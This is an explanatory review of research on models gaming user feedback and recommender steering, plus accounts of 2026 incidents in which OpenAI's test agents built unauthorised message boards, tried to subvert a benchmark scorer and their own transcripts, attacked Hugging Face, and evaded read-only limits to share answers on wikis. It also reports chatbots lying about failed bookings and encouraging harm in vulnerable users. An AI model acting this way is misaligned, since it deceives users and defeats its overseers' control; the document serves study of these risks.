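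In one setting, the model tried to book a flight or other service for a user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user could not see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it raised doubts about the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

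In another experiment, users described problems such as a temptation to use drugs, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model learned to do this within a few rounds, even though developers had trained the original model to be safe.

Williams and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic by having most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, the model learned to encourage it in those users and behaved well with the others. The model could recognise these users from their background descriptions, which implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But the effect persisted when the researchers used descriptions that did not call them gullible.

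The rarity of these users does not protect them. Suppose that encouragement scores one point more than sound advice with a susceptible user and one point less with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower the average score by 0.96 points, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.02. The gain is small, but scores with other users don't fall, so training can favour this selective encouragement as long as the model can tell the users apart.

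Targeting also makes the behaviour hard to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them regardless of the truth). Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

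Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful.

When the researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good. They call this motivated reasoning and caution that the written explanation may not reflect how the model chose its reply.

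Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are now old. Other language models simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward harmful replies, but it shows that a small minority could be enough for a model to learn to give them. Williams and colleagues expected longer-term optimisation to make manipulation more effective, as it had in simulated recommenders, but training became unstable when they tried optimising over as many as ten steps.

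### Hearts and thumbs from real users

Within a year, two companies described what happened when they trained chatbots on real users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these hearts, then used its predictions to train a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama.

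They kept separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and compared three versions of the model that gave predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts was 9.7% higher with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 0, and 28% higher with a weight of 0.3. Both versions that gave weight to hearts scored lower on helpfulness and safety than the one that didn't, and helpfulness fell more with the larger weight.

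The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and Han and colleagues found that a model optimised too hard for hearts exploited this habit by repeating closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because people rarely respond warmly to being refused. Real users can therefore produce the same kind of faulty signal as simulated ones, although this experiment did not measure deception.

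OpenAI went further and released its model to everyone. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem, since users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It did not publish a test that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

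User approval also influenced the decision to release the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. This resembles the outer selection process in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, because OpenAI trained the model partly on approval and then used approval to decide whether to release it.

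By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen enough of the problem to change the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That may discourage flattery that people soon regret. But in the recommender simulations, counting later engagement gave the system a stronger incentive to change its users. A longer-term measure therefore helps only if it tracks whether people are better off.

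### Gaming learned within one context window

A model can also learn to exploit feedback without further training. Its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, may contain its earlier attempts, their scores and its own notes on what to change, and each new attempt can build on these. The context window then acts as a channel from earlier attempts to later ones, which developers often provide so that the model can correct its mistakes.

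In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and the smaller versions of both. OpenAI had trained these models to be helpful, harmless and honest, but they still gamed some tasks after repeated attempts and reflection. Training GPT-4o-mini on highly scored outputs from this process seemed to make it more likely to game tasks. The researchers report that it edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

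The models are now obsolete, so the study is useful mainly for showing how the process works. A test that allows only one attempt can miss a strategy that the model would find on its tenth. An agent that runs a social media account could find such a strategy by checking the likes on its previous posts before writing the next one, even if nobody trains it on those likes.

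## What studies of real social media feeds can and cannot show

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a feed that maximises clicks can find posts its users already like, but can also change the users so that their clicks become easier to predict. He argues that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the feed gets more clicks by making its users more extreme. He writes as though real feeds have already done this and counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

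Recommenders have learned to shift preferences in simulations, including in work by Russell and others that CITRIS, a University of California research institute, has publicised. Whether real feeds do so is a separate question. Russell's claim has three parts:

- Ranking posts by expected engagement changes what people see.
- What people see changes them.
- The system selects posts because of how they will change people. We can call this steering.

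A feed could change what people see, and thereby change them, without any steering.

### How ranking changes the feed

In February 2023, Twitter's main feed ranked tweets by predicted engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared that ranking with a chronological one for 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's main feed, and the researchers added the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry accounts will find angry tweets in both lists, so the comparison partly separates the effect of the ranking from that of people's choices about whom to follow.

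Tweets selected by Twitter's ranking algorithm scored higher for anger than those in a chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings vary) overall and 0.75 SD among political tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 SD each, and participants felt worse about their opponents after reading them, by 0.17 SD.

Users valued the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they valued its political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2024) describe a problem that could explain this without any steering. Designers hope to identify users' preferences, but a recommender predicts clicks, and people sometimes click mindlessly. A ranker can therefore fill a feed with posts that readers click on but don't value, even if it doesn't change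 the readers.

Milli and colleagues also rebuilt each feed from the tweets that users said they wanted. These feeds contained less anger and partisanship, but mostly because they had fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform choosing from many more might get a different result.

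Twitter, renamed X in July 2023, continued to offer both a chronological and an algorithmic feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts in each feed from several hundred users. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 22% and 27%. The share of conservative posts was 14.6% in the chronological feed and 17.1% in the algorithmic one, a larger difference than for liberal posts, which made up 32.0% and 33.0%.

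The pattern on Facebook and Instagram was different. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users from the default algorithms to chronological feeds (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users then saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Ranking therefore changes what people see, but chronological feeds don't always show better content.

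### Whether the feed changes its readers

Most experiments on readers measure affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party. Researchers often measure it by asking people to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 degrees.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. The first three days were a baseline. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. A browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. Each of these two groups had its own control group.

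Participants who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals nearly include zero, but the effects go in opposite directions, as expected if the posts cause hostility. Participants' in-feed ratings followed the same pattern. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with at least three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation. However, they took their last measurement the day after the experiment ended, so the changes may not have lasted.

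In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test. They assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 election. One alternative moved posts up if they showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value, and a third inserted news from credible sources.

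Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap in people's warmth towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence, and participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The final survey drew only 3,739 responses, though the researchers found no sign that dropout rates differed between groups.

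Both of those experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

Within that quarter, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative than those who kept the chronological feed, by 0.12 SD on an index of attitudes to policy and current events. For example, 25.2% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not. Affective polarisation and party loyalty did not measurably change.

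Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Their attitudes moved by 0.017 SD, and the significance level reported by Gauthier and colleagues implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the original effect.

The accounts that people follow may explain the asymmetry. Of those who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. People keep following accounts after they turn the algorithm off, so it can still affect their feeds. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

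The feed changed whom people followed, which changed the posts available to the feed later. This is a real case of what Krueger and colleagues call auto-induced distributional shift. However, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and may respond differently to the same posts.

Guess and colleagues gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. This substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms, but did not significantly change polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes over three months. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. Cutting the content they saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

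### Why the experiments disagree

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The Meta experiments could measure changes in affective polarisation only to within about 0.03 SD in either direction, so they could easily have missed an effect on Facebook in 2020 of the size that Stray and colleagues found, 0.027 SD. That effect is not negligible, since affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or a little under 0.03 SD a year.

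The experiments also changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues targeted posts they had reason to think were harmful. A chronological feed changes the whole feed at once. On Facebook, it brought in more untrustworthy content but removed some uncivil content, so the effects may have partly cancelled out. Guess and colleagues also tested only switching the algorithm off. Results from X suggest that this has little effect because people keep following the accounts they followed while the algorithm was on.

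The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Seven weeks of X's algorithm changed users' opinions about current events but not their feelings about the parties, which matches Meta's result on those feelings. Feelings about parties are probably harder to change than opinions about a recent news story.

Finally, all these experiments changed the feeds of individuals while the people around them kept their usual feeds. If Facebook changed its ranking for everyone, a user's friends would behave differently too, and so would people who write posts for a living. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect in that case. They may be right, but experiments on individual feeds cannot test this.

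### What platforms train their feeds to do

Whether a system could learn to steer users depends on its training objective. Twitter published its ranking code in 2023. According to Milli and colleagues, the ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including retweeting, replying and staying on it for at least two minutes. They also cite a 2021 press report that TikTok's algorithm estimated how long a user would watch each video and how likely they were to like it or comment on it.

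These predictions are all about how a user responds to the post in front of them. A model that learns only from such responses is myopic, so any incentive to change users for later gain should be hidden from it.

But platforms also choose between rankers by running A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, to see which version keeps people coming back. Twitter's tests found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. Such tests can favour a ranker that changes its users, like the outer selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The pressure is weaker because a company that compares a handful of rankers a few times a year searches far less thoroughly than population-based training does.

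Some platforms have trained recommenders directly on users' later behaviour. YouTube's engineers have described training its recommender by reinforcement learning, using records of earlier recommendations and how users responded. In 2018, Facebook's engineers described using deep reinforcement learning to decide on notifications. Such a system could learn to change its users if its reward covers a long enough period and its inputs contain some information about people's changing preferences.

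"Long-term" engagement can mean very different periods. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study saw an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, if a recommender discounts future clicks by 1% for each post in between, a click one day later counts for about 20% of an immediate click, and a click one week later for almost nothing. If the discount is 0.1% per post, the figures are 85% and 33%, but a click seven weeks later still counts for only 0.04%. A recommender like this could learn to get someone hooked on a series of videos this evening, but it would have almost no incentive to change their politics over two months.

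Internal company documents, including those made public through court cases, could help fill in these details, but only some kinds would. A memo that sets a target for time spent on the platform is good evidence of what the company wanted but weak evidence of steering, which depends on the exact reward, the period it covers and what information the recommender has about each user. Stray and colleagues cite leaked platform experiments as one reason to think that other rankings could reduce polarisation. These results are evidence of how a ranking affects people, but they don't establish why the system selected the posts it did.

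### Why steering is hard to recognise

Suppose a platform's users become more extreme and click more often over a year. Steering would produce that pattern, but so would several other processes.

The overall click rate may rise because the mix of users has changed, even if nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 200 extreme users click on 60% of posts and 800 moderates click on 30%. If half the moderates leave, the share of extreme users rises from 20% to 33%, and the overall click rate rises from 36% to 40%. People also seek out extreme content themselves. Milli and colleagues point to studies which found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected that YouTube's recommendations led viewers there step by step.

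Ranking may also change what people post. If angry posts reach more people, some writers will learn to write angrier posts, and these will appear in chronological feeds too. Comparing ranked and chronological feeds would then understate ranking's effect on the platform as a whole.

A myopic ranker can change people by accident. It shows someone an angry post because they are likely to click on it. They become a little angrier and so more likely to click on the next angry post, which the ranker then shows them. The records of that user's feed and clicks may look just like those from a system that planned the change.

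Randomised experiments rule out some of these explanations. Two randomly chosen groups start with the same mix of users, and both can see posts from the same writers. If their opinions diverge, the difference in their feeds is the likely cause. The experiments on X provide this evidence, but they cannot separate accidental influence from steering, because either would change the opinions of the group that saw the ranked feed.

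### The argument over Russell's claim

Russell's supporters can point out that steering needs only a way to change people, a reward that counts the results, and enough data to find the connection. Gauthier and colleagues found a way to make lasting changes in people, and reinforcement learning and A/B tests can supply the reward. Large platforms also have enough data. If changing users in some way raised their later engagement by just 0.01 SD, an A/B test with about 157,000 people in each group, which a large platform can easily run, would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Supporters can add that the lack of direct evidence means little, since outsiders cannot look for steering inside a company's systems.

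Critics can reply that detecting an effect in an A/B test is much easier than learning to cause one. If a user clicks more in March, the recommender would have to identify which of the thousands of posts it showed them in January caused the increase. It can gain far more, and far sooner, by better predicting what the user already likes. Introducing someone to a channel they then watch every week will also raise later clicks, but most people wouldn't call that changing their preferences.

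These experiments also cast doubt on Russell's premise that extreme users are worth more to the feed, although none of them tested whether people became easier to predict as they became more polarised. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that the hostile posts they had flagged got no more than other political posts. Moving those hostile posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement. When Stray and colleagues tried to make feeds less polarising, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, but about 0.3 minutes a day more on X. If polarised users were especially profitable, we would expect these changes to have reduced engagement more than they did.

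This is evidence against the specific claim that a recommender gains by making people more extreme. It is weaker evidence against the general claim that a recommender gains by changing people, because it could change them in other ways, such as making them check the app out of habit.

Russell's account is weakest in its claims about broad political consequences. Affective polarisation in the United States was rising for about two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet, and many other countries have had no similar rise. These patterns are hard to reconcile with feeds being the main cause. It is still not known whether any recommender has learned to steer its users on a smaller scale.

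### The experiment that would tell them apart

A platform could first test whether a recommender gains anything by changing people. It would give two random groups different feeds for several months, then give both the same feed and compare how often each group clicks and how well the platform can predict those clicks. If the groups behave alike, the recommender had no incentive to change people in that way.

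If there is a difference, the platform would need to retrain the recommender in a setting where it gains nothing by changing people, and see whether its choices change. This applies Kenton and colleagues' test for directed influence to a feed. Engineers could train two copies on the same amount of data. One would learn in the usual way, by recommending posts to the same people over time and receiving credit for their later clicks. The other would keep everything it had learned about its first group of people, but make its later recommendations to a closely similar group who had not seen its earlier posts.

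The swap matters because recommenders may show people posts they are unlikely to click on just to find out what they like. The second copy still benefits from this, since the new people have similar tastes. It does not benefit from having changed anyone's opinions, because the people it changed have gone. It would be strong evidence of steering if the first copy gave up more immediate clicks than the second to show posts that shift opinions, and did so mainly with people whose opinions can shift. If both copies make the same choices and people's opinions move anyway, the influence is probably accidental. The two groups would have to be closely matched, or differences between them could produce a false result.

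Outsiders could attempt a small version by training their own recommender on volunteers, using a browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues used. That would show whether a recommender can learn to steer real people, but not whether a company's system does. If they split a sample the size of Stray and colleagues' into two groups, they would reliably detect only effects on later engagement of about 0.06 standard deviations or more. They would also be rewarding the recommender for changing the volunteers, possibly including their politics, and the volunteers would have to consent without knowing which way it might push them.

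## Test agents that set up message boards for one another in 2026

After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders spend six days at the company and read more than a thousand transcripts of its agents at work. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

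In September, other researchers described a second case, in which agents had used public wikis to share answers to timed questions. In both cases, the agents were working on routine tasks, and the channel connected them to other agents.

### A package store with other users

The agents in July were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The instructions told agents that they would fail if they got the flag any other way.

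For an estimated 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw cannot yield the flag. The benchmark's developers included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw can be exploited. In OpenAI's own records, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model it had tested. This figure may be lower than the estimate because OpenAI's scorer did not check which flaw an agent had used, so a model could have passed some impossible tasks in another way.

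Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. It could install software from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran for all the agents. As Wijk and colleagues explain, the store does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see which packages other agents had fetched. Stuck agents often searched the store for help with their task and came across these traces.

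OpenAI allowed the agents to use the store for packages but did not intend them to use it for conversation. One agent wrote that the message board was risky because its task did not tell agents to help one another.

Tasks that no model had solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

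### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. This agent had already found that it could create directories in the store and that other agents could read the directory names. It created a directory whose name was a request for ideas.

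Other agents found the message and replied in the same way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Most early posts were questions and requests, and some agents looked for others with exactly the same task.

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that the flags could be computed from public information. Another agent later captured its real flag and confirmed that it matched the computed one, so the agents using the board had an answer to every task.

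The agents had also read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They inferred from it that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained without the specified flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its computed flag, because they expected the scorer to notice.

OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the computed flag would have passed. The agents did not know this and spent the next few days trying to get past the check. Some projects aimed to change the target programs or the scoring. Others aimed to alter the records of the agents' own actions, which succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts in small tests.

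About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer then organised much of the work and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this agent, directly or through others.

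The board's users also developed conventions. They could call a "hold" on shared equipment or veto a plan, and on 9 July they began to set up directories as personal mailboxes. At least two agents seem to have invented the mailbox independently. The first received nothing after announcing its mailbox, but the second got replies, and the practice spread. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. Nineteen of them sent 429 signed messages that day.

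Coordination often failed, too. Agents overwrote one another's work and ignored holds, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead with it.

The work on the scorer led agents to attack Hugging Face, because the company's servers might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. Over the next few days, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied private data and code.

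On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. After one of them showed that the first stage worked, the share quickly rose above 90%. By the afternoon, about 60% of the messages and files on the board were about the attack.

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended the agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on the 19th and on the 20th connected it to the attack.

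By 13 July, the end of the period studied, the agents had found no general way past the check they expected. OpenAI says this activity did not improve the agents' scores.

### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. They had a language model read each agent's written reasoning and label the motives it expressed. One agent could have several:

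| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model judged that about 60 of them were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. Many agents had no clear account of how the attack would help. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that even logs of failed attempts might contain something new.

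Agents frequently acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and declined to join. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and no email was sent. But ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

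These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read the transcripts. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), and the model's analysis came to well over a thousand pages, so the investigators could check only some of it. They found a number of errors and expect that others remain. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, which could make the agents look better intentioned and better organised than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model.

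The percentages in the table come from a single pass that nobody inspected closely. The preference for information about the scorer is large enough that it would remain even with many labelling errors, but the difference between 25 and 21 means little. The message counts are more reliable because they come largely from text-matching rules applied to a copy of the board.

The agents' stated reasons for joining may also not be their real ones. Williams and colleagues found that a chatbot trained on user ratings almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Similarly, an agent that says it joined to learn about the scorer may have joined mainly because hundreds of others had.

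The transcripts also come only from agents that touched the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so these 1,200 were at most 12% of them. The figure of more than 90% therefore describes only agents that had found the board, and doesn't show how a typical agent on the benchmark behaved.

### Whether using the board paid

An agent with an impossible task had good reason to ask for help, because it could expect to score nothing by working alone and sending a message took little effort. Many agents ran for days, so a reply could arrive in time to be useful. Users of the board even got what they needed, which was a flag that the scorer would accept.

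After that, the attack could not raise the agents' scores. It seemed useful to them only because they misunderstood how the scorer worked. Planners are prone to such mistakes, and the message board made this one worse because each new agent could read there that the computed flags would fail.

The agents could not easily correct the mistake by trial and error. Any agent that submitted a computed flag would have passed, but its run would have ended before it could tell the others. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had submitted, and one of these attempts revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Wijk and colleagues do not report that agents using the board ever learned whether a computed flag had passed.

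Agents' interest in their own scores also doesn't explain why so many of them helped others. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task so that they could gather information for the rest. Organisers sought out volunteers that had little budget left or were already poisoned, and pressured those that hesitated. A poisoned agent expected to fail whatever it did, so even a slight tendency to cooperate could be enough to make it help. One such agent, which still had a very large budget, reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing its run was therefore rational.

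### Where the habit came from

An evaluation does not normally change a model's weights, so the agents cannot have learned the habit from rewards in July. They must have learned it in training or worked it out during the evaluation, and OpenAI's account suggests both.

The earliest known message dates from 12 May. During a training run, an agent needed a protein database file it could not reach, and it reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy. It left a note in the store asking for the file, although it had written that this would probably not work. Other agents began to find such notes the next day. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents posted using access the company had given them and did not need to exploit any weakness.

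This first note looks like planning, since the agent described the idea before trying it. But the agent wrote it during training, where success can reinforce a behaviour. OpenAI's later review of its agents' reasoning found that, in rare cases, models had learned to use improvised channels during training, which then reinforced the behaviour. In one run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

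OpenAI also trains its models to delegate work to other agents through an official tool. It believes that the improvised channels began when models generalised from this training to tasks without the tool. That would help to explain why the agents helped one another. Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward an agent when an unrelated agent succeeds, but training on joint tasks can reward helping a partner.

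The explanation is plausible, but a rising rate in one training run is weak evidence for it. The model also got better at probing its surroundings during training, which alone might explain why it found more shared stores. Training a similar model without the official tool would distinguish between the two explanations.

The events of early July are better evidence that agents did not depend on old messages. OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage, which erased the existing board. Within about a day of the evaluations restarting, agents had set up two new boards. The founder of the larger one did not know about the other, which had started about five hours earlier.

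The number of agents matters as well. If only one agent in 5,000 ever thought of leaving a message for others (an invented rate), a test of 100 agents would have a 2% chance of producing at least one message, while a run of 20,000 would have a 98% chance. When agents share a store, one message can be enough to start an exchange, because the others only have to notice it and reply.

Wijk and colleagues could not investigate these causes because their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. They also had no access to the main model, a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the company told them that its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators therefore could not test whether the model would still post if the board brought it no benefit. Their evidence was a detailed record of one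 occurrence, from which OpenAI could remove non-public information. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

### Answers on a dormant wiki

Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, discovered the second case when they searched the internet in late August for traces of unauthorised agents. They found about 18,000 posts by agents using more than 3,700 names they had given themselves. Most of the posts were on DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in the previous decade. The researchers published their findings and a copy of the posts at collusion.wiki.

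The posts show that the agents were searching the web to answer series of questions, usually five per series. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then about 43 minutes of free time before it saw the next question. It had 65 seconds to answer that one. The Nightingale researchers suggest that the designers may have wanted agents to use the free time to gather whatever they might need.

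Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that found its next question on the wiki could look up the answer during the free time, or copy it. Suppose an agent can answer 30% of unfamiliar questions in 65 seconds, and 90% of those it has prepared for (invented figures). On its own, it would get an average of 1.2 of the last four questions right. If two of the four were on the wiki, it would get an average of 2.4 right.

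This explains why agents would read the wiki and ask for answers there, but it less easily explains why an agent would post an answer to a question it had already finished. Some posts may have been the agent's own notes. For example, agents stored parts of a large American education dataset across several pages. OpenAI's technical report describes the same progression in training, where agents left notes as a form of memory and others then found them and realised that other agents were there. An agent could also answer one question in the hope that another agent would answer its next one.

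The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the web, but they got around that restriction. The wiki was therefore a prohibited channel, even though the tasks were harmless.

According to a timeline by the developer Simon Willison, agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting lists of links on DSEWiki on 24 May. A moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June. The main surge began on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits in a week. On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they started making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

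The Nightingale researchers attribute the posts to OpenAI's agents for several reasons. Many of the names refer to OpenAI, and 98.5% of the apparent agent edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses. Visits from addresses registered to OpenAI began on 21 June, the day before the posting stopped. OpenAI has since acknowledged the German wiki.

The researchers could see what agents posted but not their chains of thought, so they had to infer motives from the posts. They also do not know whether the tasks were part of training or testing. If the tasks were training, higher scores could have reinforced the sharing, whereas agents being tested must have already had the habit or worked it out during the task. The names agents gave themselves are a poor guide to how many agents there were, because one agent could use more than one name. Agents that never posted left no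 edits, so nobody outside OpenAI can say what share of agents posted.

### More sites, and a dispute about how many swarms

Once the wiki was public, volunteers looked for other sites that agents had used. On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the Nightingale researchers had identified several more websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had posted messages and shared data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that ten sites had been added to the original report. Members of a volunteer group called Swarmchasers claimed to have found likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

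Most of these finds consist of a few posts. Many lack independent confirmation, and nobody has traced most of the new sites to a company. OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios published its article, and promised a framework for disclosing similar events.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity on the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that incident. The company said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. The Nightingale researchers also believe the agents on the wiki were not the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

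Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, treats the wikis as a missing part of the same story. He argues that the wikis show agents will build a message board even for a harmless task, and that OpenAI knew about this before the attack. He also thinks the backup pages explain why agents on the July board began their messages with "zz". He calls the decision not to disclose the wiki activity a very bad one and wants disclosure to be mandatory.

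Part of this dispute depends on what counts as the same group. The runs were almost certainly different, because the tasks differed and the wiki had been quiet for almost a week when the July board began. But the same model could have powered both, or two models could have learned the habit in similar training.

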